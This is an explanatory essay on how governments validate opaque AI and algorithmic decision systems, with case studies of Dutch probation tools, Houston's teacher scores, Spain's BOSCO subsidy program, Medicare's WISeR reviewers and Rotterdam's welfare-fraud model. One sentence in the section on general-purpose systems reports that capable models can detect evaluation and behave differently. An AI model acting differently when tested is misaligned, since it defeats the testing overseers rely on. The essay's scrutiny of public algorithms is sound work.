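# Black-box AI in public policymaking and whether humans can still check its methods

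## What it takes to check how a government system decides

Governments use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which companies to inspect, whether a prisoner goes free early and, more recently, what a regulation should contain. Some of these systems follow rules written by programmers. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from records of past cases. Learned rules can be too complex for even experts to follow by inspecting them, and a system with such rules is called a black box.

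The US federal government listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611. In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 systems at 70 organisations, 167 of them experimental. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms, and for more than half, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the opportunities. The Court concluded that the government does not know whether many of its AI systems work as intended.

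Validation means checking that a system applies known and lawful criteria, applies them correctly, and is still the system that somebody approved. The criteria are the facts about a case that the system considers and the weight it gives each one.

### One person's case and everyone's rule

Bell's essay on American administrative law, *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021), divides the coercive work of agencies into enforcement, adjudication and rulemaking. Enforcement and adjudication concern a particular person or firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the US stock markets, runs company filings and trading records through a system that flags possible insider trading, and staff then choose whom to investigate. The Social Security Administration has used a model to estimate how likely a disability claim is to succeed, so that officials can move probable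 awards to the front of the queue, though a judge still decides each claim.

An agency's rule binds everyone it covers. In 1960 the Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying once they turned sixty, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule also grounded many pilots who, as Bell points out, had a lower risk than many pilots under sixty.

These two uses need different checks. A claimant who disputes a decision can point to something in the file, such as a wrong income figure or a missing doctor's letter. No file settles whether sixty is the right age. There the check falls on the evidence and the reasoning, and in the United States the public usually gets to comment on both before a rule takes effect. Bell doubts that machine learning can supply reasoning of the required kind. Suppose a model finds that accidents among truck drivers go together with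 low credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. An agency that wrote those facts into a licensing rule would have to explain what they have to do with driving, and Bell expects courts to strike the rule down if it could not. (The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more optimistic, and Bell says so.)

In practice the two uses are hard to separate. A model that scores one claimant applies the same learned rules to every claimant, so those rules amount to a policy, even if no official chose them. Changing the rules changes the policy for everyone, although each person sees only their own score.

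### Why public bodies owe reasons

A shopper can ignore an online store's suggestion, but someone who needs a disability benefit cannot apply to another government for it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions and to communicate them to the people affected. This duty is part of a wider relationship, described in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020), in which a public body must explain and justify its conduct to an outside forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. If the body cannot explain its conduct, the forum has little basis for doing any of these.

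Under American law, an agency also may not announce one standard and apply another, however consistently it does so. The Supreme Court held this in *Allentown Mack*, a 1998 case in which a company had refused to bargain with a union, claiming a reasonable doubt that most workers still supported the union. The labour board's announced standard was reasonable doubt, but in practice it demanded proof that the union had lost its majority. Bell argues that a machine-learning model does the same thing by producing and applying a hidden standard that differs from the published one.

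Giving an official the final decision does not obviously help. Gerrits's article *Soul of a new machine* argues that an administrator who cannot retrace how a system reached its recommendation is free to follow or ignore it, but can explain that choice only by a personal sense of what is fair.

This duty is not absolute. American courts review agencies deferentially, and agencies have traditionally had discretion over whom to investigate, on the theory that an investigation that finds nothing does no legal harm. Private firms are not wholly exempt from the duty either. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats both public bodies and some private decision-makers as agents of the public, whose secrecy can serve their own interests at the public's expense. But a public body must account for its decisions by default, while somebody usually has to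 establish that a firm has the same duty.

### Four questions

Validation breaks down into four questions, and a system can pass any three of them and fail the other.

1. Which criteria does the system apply?
2. Are those criteria lawful and sensible?
3. Does the output follow from them?
4. Is the system still the one that people approved?

A Dutch case shows why the questions need separate answers. The probation service, Reclassering Nederland, used algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year to estimate whether a convict or suspect would reoffend, and judges used the resulting reports in sentencing. In 2020 researchers warned the justice ministry that one of the tools, Oxrec, used postcodes, which could amount to indirect ethnic profiling. They were challenging the lawfulness of the criteria, and the service's answer was that the scientific evidence of the time justified looking at neighbourhood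 and income.

In February 2026, government inspectors found a different kind of fault, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The formulas for convicted people and suspects had been swapped since 2018. Oxrec also mishandled drug use, left out serious psychological problems and relied on data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases the estimated risk was too low. To find the swap, someone had to work out the correct scores for known cases and compare them with the tool's results; arguing about postcodes would not have exposed it. The probation service has since stopped using the tools.

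Oxrec was probably not an isolated case. *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) found that three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The failings among the other six included inadequate control over performance.

### How a model gets its rules

An invented example illustrates the difference between written and learned rules. A city offers a grant to tenants who struggle to pay their rent. The form asks for monthly income, number of children and monthly rent. One applicant earns €1,600, has two children and pays €700.

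In a hand-coded system, a programmer writes a rule that pays the grant if income is below €1,400 plus €200 per child and rent is more than 30% of income. For this family, the income ceiling is €1,800 and the rent threshold is €480, so they qualify. Any official can compare the rule with the statute and redo the calculation on paper.

**As a regression.** Now the city has records of 10,000 past applications, each with the three facts and the caseworker's decision, and it lets a program find the rule. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, turns the facts into a score and the score into a probability:

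score = 1.0 − 0.002 × income + 0.4 × children + 0.003 × rent

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The program learned those four numbers from the caseworker's past decisions. Training can start with all of them at zero, which gives every applicant a probability of one half. The program compares each prediction with the caseworker's decision and adjusts each weight in proportion to (decision − probability) × fact, where a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. It repeats this over all the records until further adjustment no longer improves the fit. The same process, at any scale, fits Busuioc's general description of machine learning, in which the method determines which features of a case contribute to the result and how much weight each carries, then applies them to new cases.

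The family's score is 1.0 − 3.2 + 0.8 + 2.1 = 0.7, which gives a probability of about 67%. The cut-off is 50%, so they get the grant. An auditor can read the policy from the formula. A child counts for as much as €200 less income, which matches the old rule, but the income ceiling is gone. A family of the same size with an income of €3,000 and a rent of €1,500 scores 0.3 and also gets the grant, though the hand-coded rule would have refused them outright. Anyone who knows the statute can spot this change in a few minutes. That is the main advantage of a glass-box model, which is learned from data but has rules an expert can still read.

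A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no questions. To build one, the program tries every possible yes/no question (is income below €1,510? below €1,520?), keeps the one that best separates past grants from past refusals, and repeats the search within each resulting group. One short tree is easy to read, but a random forest consists of several hundred trees, each built from a different random sample of the records, and its answer is the majority result. For example, if a forest has 300 trees with 50 questions each, and 204 of the trees result in "grant" for a family, the family gets the money.

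The auditor can print all 15,000 questions and still learn little from them. The effect of having another child is no longer a single number. A third child might change the results of forty trees at an income of €1,600 and of none at €1,620. The system may well contain the mistake about families on €3,000, but nobody will find it by reading the questions.

The only remaining option is to feed in made-up applicants and record the results. This works rather well when the decision depends on three facts, such as income, children and rent, because about 200,000 invented families cover nearly every realistic combination. With thirty yes/no facts there are more than a billion combinations, and testers have to guess which ones matter. Neural networks, the layered models behind most recent AI, are even more complex. Busuioc describes networks with thousands of features and millions of weights, in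 which the features may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity, and her scheme has become a standard starting point. A method may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the people examining it lack the technical training to follow it, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016), a paper on data-driven decisions for public purposes, calls these intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. It recommends education and independent expert advisers to address illiterate opacity, and simpler models to address intrinsic opacity. It regards secrecy as hard to remove because companies and governments both have an interest in keeping it.

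Mistaking one source of opacity for another leads to the wrong remedy. Publishing the 15,000 questions in the rent example would end the secrecy but not reduce the complexity. The reverse mistake is to treat a trade secret as a scientific problem. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, has a reputation as a black box. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the tool's reasoning can be understood in principle and that the barrier is legal, since a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the company gave access.

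Researchers disagree about whether governments need complex models at all. Rystrøm and colleagues call the tension between flexibility and readability a technical inevitability, and add that a model kept simple tends to fit the majority well and unusual cases badly. Busuioc, however, cites research in which models with two or three features predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which has 137. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Rystrøm and colleagues see the gains from black-box models mainly in images, text and other data with very many dimensions. The case for accepting an unreadable model looks much weaker for benefit files, which are usually short tables of facts.

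Cofone and Strandburg think the discussion exaggerates complexity. Much about even the most inscrutable model can be disclosed, including what data it was trained on and how often it errs for different groups of people. Disclosing these error rates reveals no trade secrets and doesn't help anyone cheat, so Cofone and Strandburg would require the decision-maker to explain the pattern or disclose more if it looks wrong. This is outcome testing, which compares a system's results with what later proves true, without examining how the system works inside. It can show that something is wrong without showing which criterion is responsible.

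Burrell's scheme describes a method at one moment, but the method may have changed since someone last checked it. Disclosure, expertise and a simpler model don't help an inspector examining an outdated version.

### Five kinds of system

"AI" covers tools that differ greatly in what an outsider can examine. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that 50 gave too little detail to tell what kind of system they discussed. Their own typology sorts systems into five classes, distinguished by technical differences that change what officials, citizens or auditors can do.

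| Type | Where its rules come from | Example in Rystrøm and colleagues | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Programmers write them | Florida's ACCESS platform for benefit eligibility | Every rule, line by line |
| Glass-box | Learned from data, in a form experts can read | Allegheny County's screening tool, which scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 | The facts that count and the weight of each |
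| Black-box | Learned from data for one task, too complex to read | Amazon's abandoned CV screener (a private system) | Usually the training data and development records; otherwise only behaviour on test cases |
| General-purpose | An outside company trains a model on broad material and the agency adapts it | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners | The agency's own instructions and the answers to its own test questions; seldom the training data |
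| Agentic | A general-purpose model with access to tools, acting over many steps | Estonia's Bürokratt, a planned go-between for citizens and agencies | Records of what it did, and its conduct while it runs |

A readable rule can still be unsound. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a hand-coded rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months at a stretch. The rule is easy to read, but it may exclude women on maternity leave. The American benefit platforms in the first row used no machine learning, and they mostly failed because programmers had coded the law incorrectly. Thousands of intersecting rules, or a regression with thousands of variables, can also be too complex for a person to follow, so readability is a matter of degree.

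An auditor has to run experiments on a black-box model, because reading it doesn't show how it decides. Amazon's hiring screener, trained on ten years of CVs, marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, though no single line of its code contained that rule. Explanation software can produce an account of a single decision afterwards, but that account only approximates the model.

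General-purpose systems, including the language models behind chatbots, come from an outside supplier. The agency did not train the model, may know little about how it was trained, and may be tempted to rely on the supplier's test results. New York's chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. When asked to explain an answer, such a system produces fluent text that may not reflect how it reached that answer. Officials can still check a written justification against the law and the case file, whatever produced it. Rost raises a harder problem, which is that the most capable recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently. This undermines testing, the one method that still worked when people could not read how a system makes its decisions.

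Agentic systems take a series of actions rather than producing a single output to review, so checking has to happen while they run. Rystrøm and colleagues found no study of an agentic system in their sample of 91 papers, though the sample favours older work.

### Three meanings of "the system reprograms itself"

People who say that a government system reprograms itself may mean any of three things.

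The mildest form is ordinary training, in which a program derives weights from past records once and the weights stay fixed until people replace them. The result is called a locked model. The regression and the forest in the rent example are both locked, so they apply the same rules to the thousandth application as to the first.

A self-learning system keeps adjusting its criteria while in use. If the rent model updated its weights every night based on new decisions, two identical families could get different answers a month apart, and an audit done in January would no longer describe the model in use in June.

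In the strongest sense, a program rewrites its own code, changing its procedure as well as the numbers in it. The rent model, for example, would have to start collecting a fourth fact or change how it learns.

Writing on the subject often conflates these. *Soul of a new machine* uses "self-learning" for a model that learns from historical data, for one whose structure shifts continuously as new data arrive, and for a machine that selects and shapes its own algorithms. Bell, too, says in a note that machine-learning algorithms are dynamic and can keep revising themselves in response to later data. They can, but whoever sets up an agency's system chooses whether to let it do so.

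The evidence suggests that governments normally use locked models, which do not keep learning once deployed. In mid-2026, Rystrøm and colleagues listed continual learning among developments that may come, and contrasted it with systems that are static after training. The most direct search for learning systems, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms*, dates from 2021. Ministries reported 86 predictive and prescriptive algorithms to the auditors, who found some that learned but none that was fully self-learning, and people always took part in the learning process. About a third of the 86 made decisions automatically, all in simple administrative tasks such as sending confirmation letters. The auditors could examine every algorithm they identified and said that none was a black box to them.

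That finding has limits besides its age. The ministries chose what to report, and virtually none had a complete list of its own algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit also took "fully self-learning" to mean carrying out policy without human intervention, so the label depended on whether people were involved, not on whether the system's criteria changed. A model that updated every night under an official's supervision would have counted only as "learning". Rystrøm and colleagues give no government example of a program that rewrites its own code.

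Even a locked model can change after people approve it, because staff may retrain it or a supplier may replace the language model underneath a chatbot with a newer version. Rystrøm and colleagues advise researchers to record the exact version of any language model they study, because different models perform differently on public-sector tasks. The same reasoning applies to an agency that approved last year's version. The problem is worse with self-learning systems, whose criteria change without anyone deciding to change them. When an American agency wants to amend a regulation, it normally has to publish the proposal and take comments. Bell expects judges to be uneasy about decision rules that change outside that procedure without explanation.

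## Secret formulas in Houston's teacher scores and Spain's electricity subsidy

Courts in Texas and Spain have ruled on methods that an expert could have read if the owner had not kept them secret. The Texas case concerned a private company's formula for rating teachers, and the Spanish case concerned a program owned by the government.

### How Houston scored its teachers

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly by their pupils' test results. It licensed the software, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the company SAS. A value-added score estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress, so a teacher whose pupils start far behind can still score well.

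The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlines the calculation. SAS compares the average test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate could be off by chance. The district sorted the resulting score, called the Teacher Gain Index, into five ratings.

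| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

An invented example shows how one teacher's score depends on everyone else's. Suppose a grade has only four teachers, whose pupils gained 10, 12, 14 and 16 points on average. The overall average is 13, so the first teacher is 3 points short. With a standard error of 1.4, her index is −3 / 1.4 = −2.14, or "well below". Now suppose the fourth class's gain was a typing error and should have been 12. The overall average drops to 12, her index becomes −2 / 1.4 = −1.43, and she moves up to "below", even though her own pupils' results have not changed.

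One correction would change the average far less across a whole state. But SAS calculated the scores to two decimal places and the ratings had fixed cutoffs, so a teacher at −2.01 and another at −1.99 got different ratings. The teachers' expert witness saw no meaningful difference between them.

Pupil performance made up half of a Houston teacher's appraisal until 2014, and 30% in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a target of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals on whether the district met that target. In each of the next few years it parted with 20% to 25% of those teachers.

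### What the district could not recompute

SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and refused to show them to the teachers or the district. The district therefore could not recompute the scores it received, and the Texas court noted that the district did not audit them or pay anyone else to. Teachers got a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's instruction attributed to them. The district conceded that nobody could reproduce a score from this information. The teachers' expert tried and failed to reproduce the scores, even with much more access to the underlying code than any teacher had.

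Even with the formula and the code, a Houston teacher could not have checked her score without the test results of all her pupils, past and present, and of the pupils across the state used for comparison. Those are records about other people's children, which a district cannot freely share.

Finding a mistake did not help much either. The district explained in its FAQ that it could not recalculate one teacher's score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change all the other teachers' reports. The judge, Stephen Smith, was troubled that cost took priority over accuracy, and more troubled by what he called the system's "house-of-cards fragility". If one wrong score can alter the rest, a teacher would have to check every score to be sure of her own.

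### The ruling and the settlement

The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. The district asked for summary judgment, which decides a claim without a trial. In May 2017 Judge Smith granted it on every claim except one.

The surviving claim was about due process. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state may not take a person's property without a fair procedure, and a teacher's job under a current contract counts as property. Earlier rulings required a school district to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Smith relied on *Banks*, a 1982 appeal by two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted their own tests, and the appeal court held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute for a chance to retest. The Texas court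 found the teachers' position stronger in one respect, because drug testing is an accepted technique, while the district admitted that academics disputed value-added scoring.

The district replied that a score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could disregard. Smith found this unbelievable, given the official targets for removing low-scoring teachers. The district also argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but said the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. He concluded that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

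The teachers lost the argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. They said that EVAAS was volatile and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. But the law requires only a rational connection between a policy and a legitimate aim, and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test growth. Smith also cited a Tennessee judge who had accepted a 68% confidence level in a similar SAS system, reasoning that a civil trial needs only 51%.

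So the ruling protected a teacher's ability to check that her score followed from the method, but left the district almost free to choose a poor method. Smith deliberately distinguished the two, using "accurate" to mean that SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data, whether or not the score measured good teaching.

The two sides settled the case in October 2017, before it reached trial. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the union's press release, which the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017) reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher as long as the teacher could not independently test or challenge the score. It also agreed to set up a panel with teachers on the appraisal process and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the AFT, the national union.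 American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported that the district would stop using the system. The term in the press release is narrower than that report and Ravitch's headline suggest, because it covers only dismissals based on scores that teachers cannot check.

### Spain's electricity subsidy

Spain gives an electricity discount, the *bono social*, to households it classes as vulnerable. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* put the discount at €85 a year for someone earning less than €940 a month, and €137 for someone earning less than €470. Since late 2017, power companies have checked applicants with BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry for ecological transition. An employee enters the applicant's and household's details, and BOSCO checks them against government records, such as tax data, and displays a green or red flag. The company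 has to follow the flag and tells the applicant the result without giving reasons.

The conditions are public. The income ceiling depends on household size and rises in special circumstances, such as a disability. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income. In its *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's supreme court, described BOSCO's source code as an attempt to translate these regulations into computer language, which makes BOSCO a hand-coded system.

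In September 2018 Civio, a Madrid foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the ministry for the code, the technical specification and any test results. The ministry did not answer. In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry then gave Civio a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and test cases, which list applicants' possible situations and how the program should respond to each.

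Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that BOSCO was turning down people who were entitled to the discount. The foundation said in court that the program refused widows and asked large families for a consent that the regulations did not require. Civio never had the code. It could still identify these two faults because the program's behaviour differed from the published rules, but it could not find out whether there were others.

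Nobody has published a figure for wrongful refusals alone, so it is hard to tell how many people lost money. Civio reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount, and blamed the faulty software, a complicated procedure and poor information about rejections. AlgorithmWatch reported more than half a million rejections, some of them caused by errors in BOSCO, and pointed out that other people may never have applied.

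### Why the state refused the code, and why it lost

The ministry objected to releasing the code mainly because outsiders could copy a program in which the state held the copyright, and attackers could search it for flaws that the ministry did not know about. A government technology official warned that an intruder might go unnoticed for long enough to read or change records of applicants' income, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. The intruder might also reach other databases or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre agreed that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

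The government's lawyers also argued that Civio did not need the code to protect anyone's rights. They said a refused applicant could show that she met the legal conditions, and a court could decide from her papers without looking at the software. Two lower courts accepted the government's position, in 2021 and 2024.

The lawyers had a point about single households, which can appeal a refusal. But the red flag that marks a refusal comes with no explanation, so a widow who trusts it has no reason to appeal. If she does appeal and wins, that corrects only her own case, and other widows will still be refused because the faulty line of code hasn't changed.

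The Tribunal Supremo overturned the lower courts on 11 September 2025. It agreed with the government that BOSCO was covered by copyright, and that the program was neither a regulation nor an official decision in its own right. But under Spain's transparency law, copyright does not automatically block access, and a court has to weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest in it. The judges gave little weight to copyright's main purposes, rewarding creators and letting them recover their investment, because the state had made the program for itself, under a legal mandate, to carry out a public task. The considerations in favor of disclosure were the discount's role in fighting energy poverty, the lack of stated reasons and the absence of any independent authority that supervised such programs. If the ministry feared misuse, it could attach conditions, such as a ban on sharing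 the code or a duty of confidentiality.

The judges accepted as fact that disclosing the code carried some security risk, but objected that the expert warning applied to every program. If that warning were enough by itself, nobody could ever obtain a public body's source code. They also objected that the lower court had not weighed the risk against anything. The judges noted that the code contained no personal data, and thought openness might even improve security, since a ministry that expects scrutiny has a reason to build software more carefully.

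Civio won the case, but it was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year. The report made enforcement of the ruling a goal for 2026. As of late August 2026, Civio's English news pages had not announced that the code had been delivered. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* makes the functional analysis, the test cases and much of the court file public. The delay fits a pattern of public bodies not complying with transparency rulings. Between 2015 and March 2025, Civio counted 324 such rulings against central government and 942 against regional and local bodies.

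### Medicare's AI reviewers

A dispute in the United States is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare public health insurance for older Americans, launched a programme called WISeR in six states. Doctors who want to be sure of payment for any of 13 services have to request approval before providing them, and private companies use AI to assess the requests. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny* by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

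On 29 January, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) for the contracts, any audits, and any tests of the technology for accuracy, bias or invented content. US agencies normally have 20 business days to respond. CMS had acknowledged the request but released nothing by the time EFF filed its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026) in March, Healthcare Dive reported.

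The lawsuit partly succeeded, and CMS began to hand over records. EFF published about 1,000 pages, which show that the companies earn money from requests they deny, unless the denial is reversed on appeal, and that poor quality scores reduce their pay by only 5–10%. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the target was 72 hours.

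Another company, Innovaccer, warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Approval figures from that period would not measure how well a model judges medical need. EFF opposes the way the programme works and chose which findings to highlight, but it also published the documents, so others can check the findings.

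By early December 2026, the records on EFF's case page included agreements with all six companies, applications from 66 firms and correspondence about failings at four of the six. EFF still said that little was known about how the algorithms work, including what data they were trained on. Outsiders can now study how Medicare pays and supervises its reviewers, but they cannot tell which facts about a patient count for or against approval.

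### When secrecy has a case

Neither the Houston nor the Spanish case seriously tested the argument, often made by officials, that people would cheat if they knew the rules. The lower Spanish court invoked an exemption that protects inspection and control, but the Tribunal Supremo dismissed it because that court had given no reasoning for it. Knowing how BOSCO works would do little to help someone cheat, because the income ceiling is already public and government records supply the income. The argument is stronger for a system that picks tax returns to inspect, because somebody who knows the threshold can stay just below it. Even then, the agency could show the method to an auditor or a judge in private.

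Trade secrets are a more substantial problem, because a company that publishes its formula may lose its business to a competitor. The Texas ruling puts the burden on the public body. SAS could keep its secret and the district could buy the product, but the district could not dismiss teachers on scores that those teachers could not check. An agency that wants to use a product for such decisions should negotiate access before it signs, including when the product is a language model from an outside supplier. This conflict did not arise in Spain, where the body that owned the secret also owed the public an explanation.

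The security argument is also reasonable, and the confidentiality terms the Tribunal Supremo suggested partly address it. However, if Civio may read the code but not publish it, it can report an error without being able to show anyone the faulty line. The public would then have to trust Civio instead of the ministry, though that is still better than having only the ministry's word.

### What disclosure leaves unsolved

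EVAAS and BOSCO were both simple enough for an expert to read. The teachers' expert called EVAAS a "black box" because SAS was withholding its equations, code and assumptions. A statistician with those and the test data could have recomputed the scores, and a programmer could compare BOSCO with the regulations if given its code. Disclosure would let experts see which criteria each system applies and check whether its results follow from them.

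Disclosure would not settle whether growth in test scores is a fair way to judge a teacher, and it would not have made Houston pay for a new analysis after someone found a mistake. The version disclosed also matters. Civio asked for the code in use in September 2018. If the ministry has changed BOSCO since, that copy would explain refusals from 2018 but might mislead people about refusals today.

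Medicare's reviewers could be harder to check than the Houston or Spanish formulas, because the six companies may be using black-box models, which people could not understand even if the companies disclosed them.

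## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model and what outsiders found inside it

Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, released a black-box model almost completely to journalists. They still had to run experiments to find out what it did, whereas an expert given Houston's formula or Spain's source code could have read it.

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people and re-examines some of them each year to check that they are entitled to what they get. In 2017 it piloted a machine-learning model built with the consultancy Accenture, and it used later versions until 2021. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. The city also picked some people at random and others by theme, such as all the men in one postcode area.

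The score had no legal effect of its own, because an official carried out every investigation, but the investigations could be harsh. Investigators went through one mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

### What the city handed over

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, sent freedom-of-information requests about such models to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam released the model itself. The process took nearly two years, according to Braun, Constantaras and colleagues in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The city first sent the code that trained the model, a list of the inputs and their relative importance, performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It released the trained model later, when it faced possible court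 action, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of the journalists' article with WIRED.

Rotterdam refused to give the journalists the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The web file behind the charts contained the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the records. They decided to keep them for the analysis and delete them after publication. The file covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, but did not show what each investigation had found.

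The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship, about 20 measures relating to the Dutch language, and 54 subjective assessments by caseworkers. For general comments, the system stored a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if the field was blank, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. Another input was a code for the person's native language. Half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city did not know what that meant.

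### How an investigation became a label

To learn from past cases, a program needs each one labelled with the right answer. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city's report on the first version, gives the exact labelling rule. The team labelled a case unlawful if the city had reclaimed money, or had ended or adjusted the benefit. The team disregarded intent because the available data could not always prove it. The rule as written does not require an adjustment to be downward.

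Someone who misunderstood a form therefore got the same label as someone who hid a job. Braun and colleagues obtained a later version, from 2020, but the Pulitzer Center reprint describes the same mixing of mistakes and fraud in it. Rotterdam itself said that many violations arose because recipients had to report small changes in income or living situation immediately, through a procedure that many of them did not understand. Weak Dutch language skills may well predict such mistakes, but that doesn't mean they predict dishonesty.

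The first team did catch one serious error in its data. Its early records dated from after the investigations, and the program learned to associate living in Breda or Suriname with often receiving benefits unlawfully. Nobody living in those places could have qualified for welfare in Rotterdam, so investigators had most likely discovered where these people really lived and corrected their files. The team then reconstructed what the city had known about each person before the investigation began.

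A harder problem was that the city only knew whether people had broken the rules if it had investigated them. It had chosen some of them at random and others because of anonymous tips or themed investigations. About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with 21% in a random sample. If neighbours report women more often than men, and tips uncover more violations than other checks do, the program will link being a woman with breaking the rules. Although age was by far the most important input, the data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

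According to a summary by Gemeente.nu, a Dutch news site about local government, the city audit office criticised the model for not learning from all recipients. The city couldn't have trained it that way because it had no outcomes for people it had never investigated. It could have limited the training data to people it had picked at random.

### How 500 trees turn a file into a score

The random forest in the rent example used the majority result from trees built separately. Rotterdam used gradient boosting, in which a program builds small trees one after another, each meant to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their values.

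In an invented example, half of the people in the records broke the rules, so the program starts by giving everyone a probability of 0.5. It then calculates each person's error by subtracting that probability from the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 for none). The error is +0.5 for people who broke the rules and −0.5 for everyone else.

Next, the program looks for yes/no questions that separate the positive errors from the negative ones. Suppose the first tree has a single question, whether the person is under 30, and 70% of the under-30s broke the rules. Their average error is 0.2. The program converts this into a value for that branch by dividing it by probability × (1 − probability):

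0.2 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.8

Adding the full 0.8 would fit the records too closely too soon, so the program adds only a fraction, such as a tenth. The total for someone under 30 goes from 0 to 0.08, and the formula from the rent example turns that total into a probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.08)) = 0.52

A person under 30 who broke the rules now has an error of 0.48, and one who did not has an error of −0.52. The program builds the second tree to fit these new errors, and repeats the process until it has 500 trees.

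To score a new file, the program runs it through every tree. In each tree, the answers lead to one end point, which has a value. If the 500 values for a recipient add up to 0.2, the score is 0.55.

Each of Rotterdam's trees had at most nine questions, so the whole model had no more than 4,500. Printing them would help as little as it did with the rent forest, because the answer to one question determines which questions come next. In a simplified tree that the journalists drew, a woman's file goes on to questions about her relationship and children, while a man's goes on to different questions. Being male can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

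### Changing one trait at a time

Braun and colleagues first compared the model's scores for real groups in the data, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the data set, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any gap in their scores came from gender. They counted the top 10% of scores in the training data as high-risk, the same cut-off the city used in its code.

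| Trait | Comparing real people | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than for men | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7 | By a factor of 1.09, with one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

Parents scored high mostly because of other things in their files, such as having been in a relationship. But something else in women's files, possibly better Dutch, partly hid the effect of gender on their scores, so an auditor who only compared real men with real women would have underestimated that effect.

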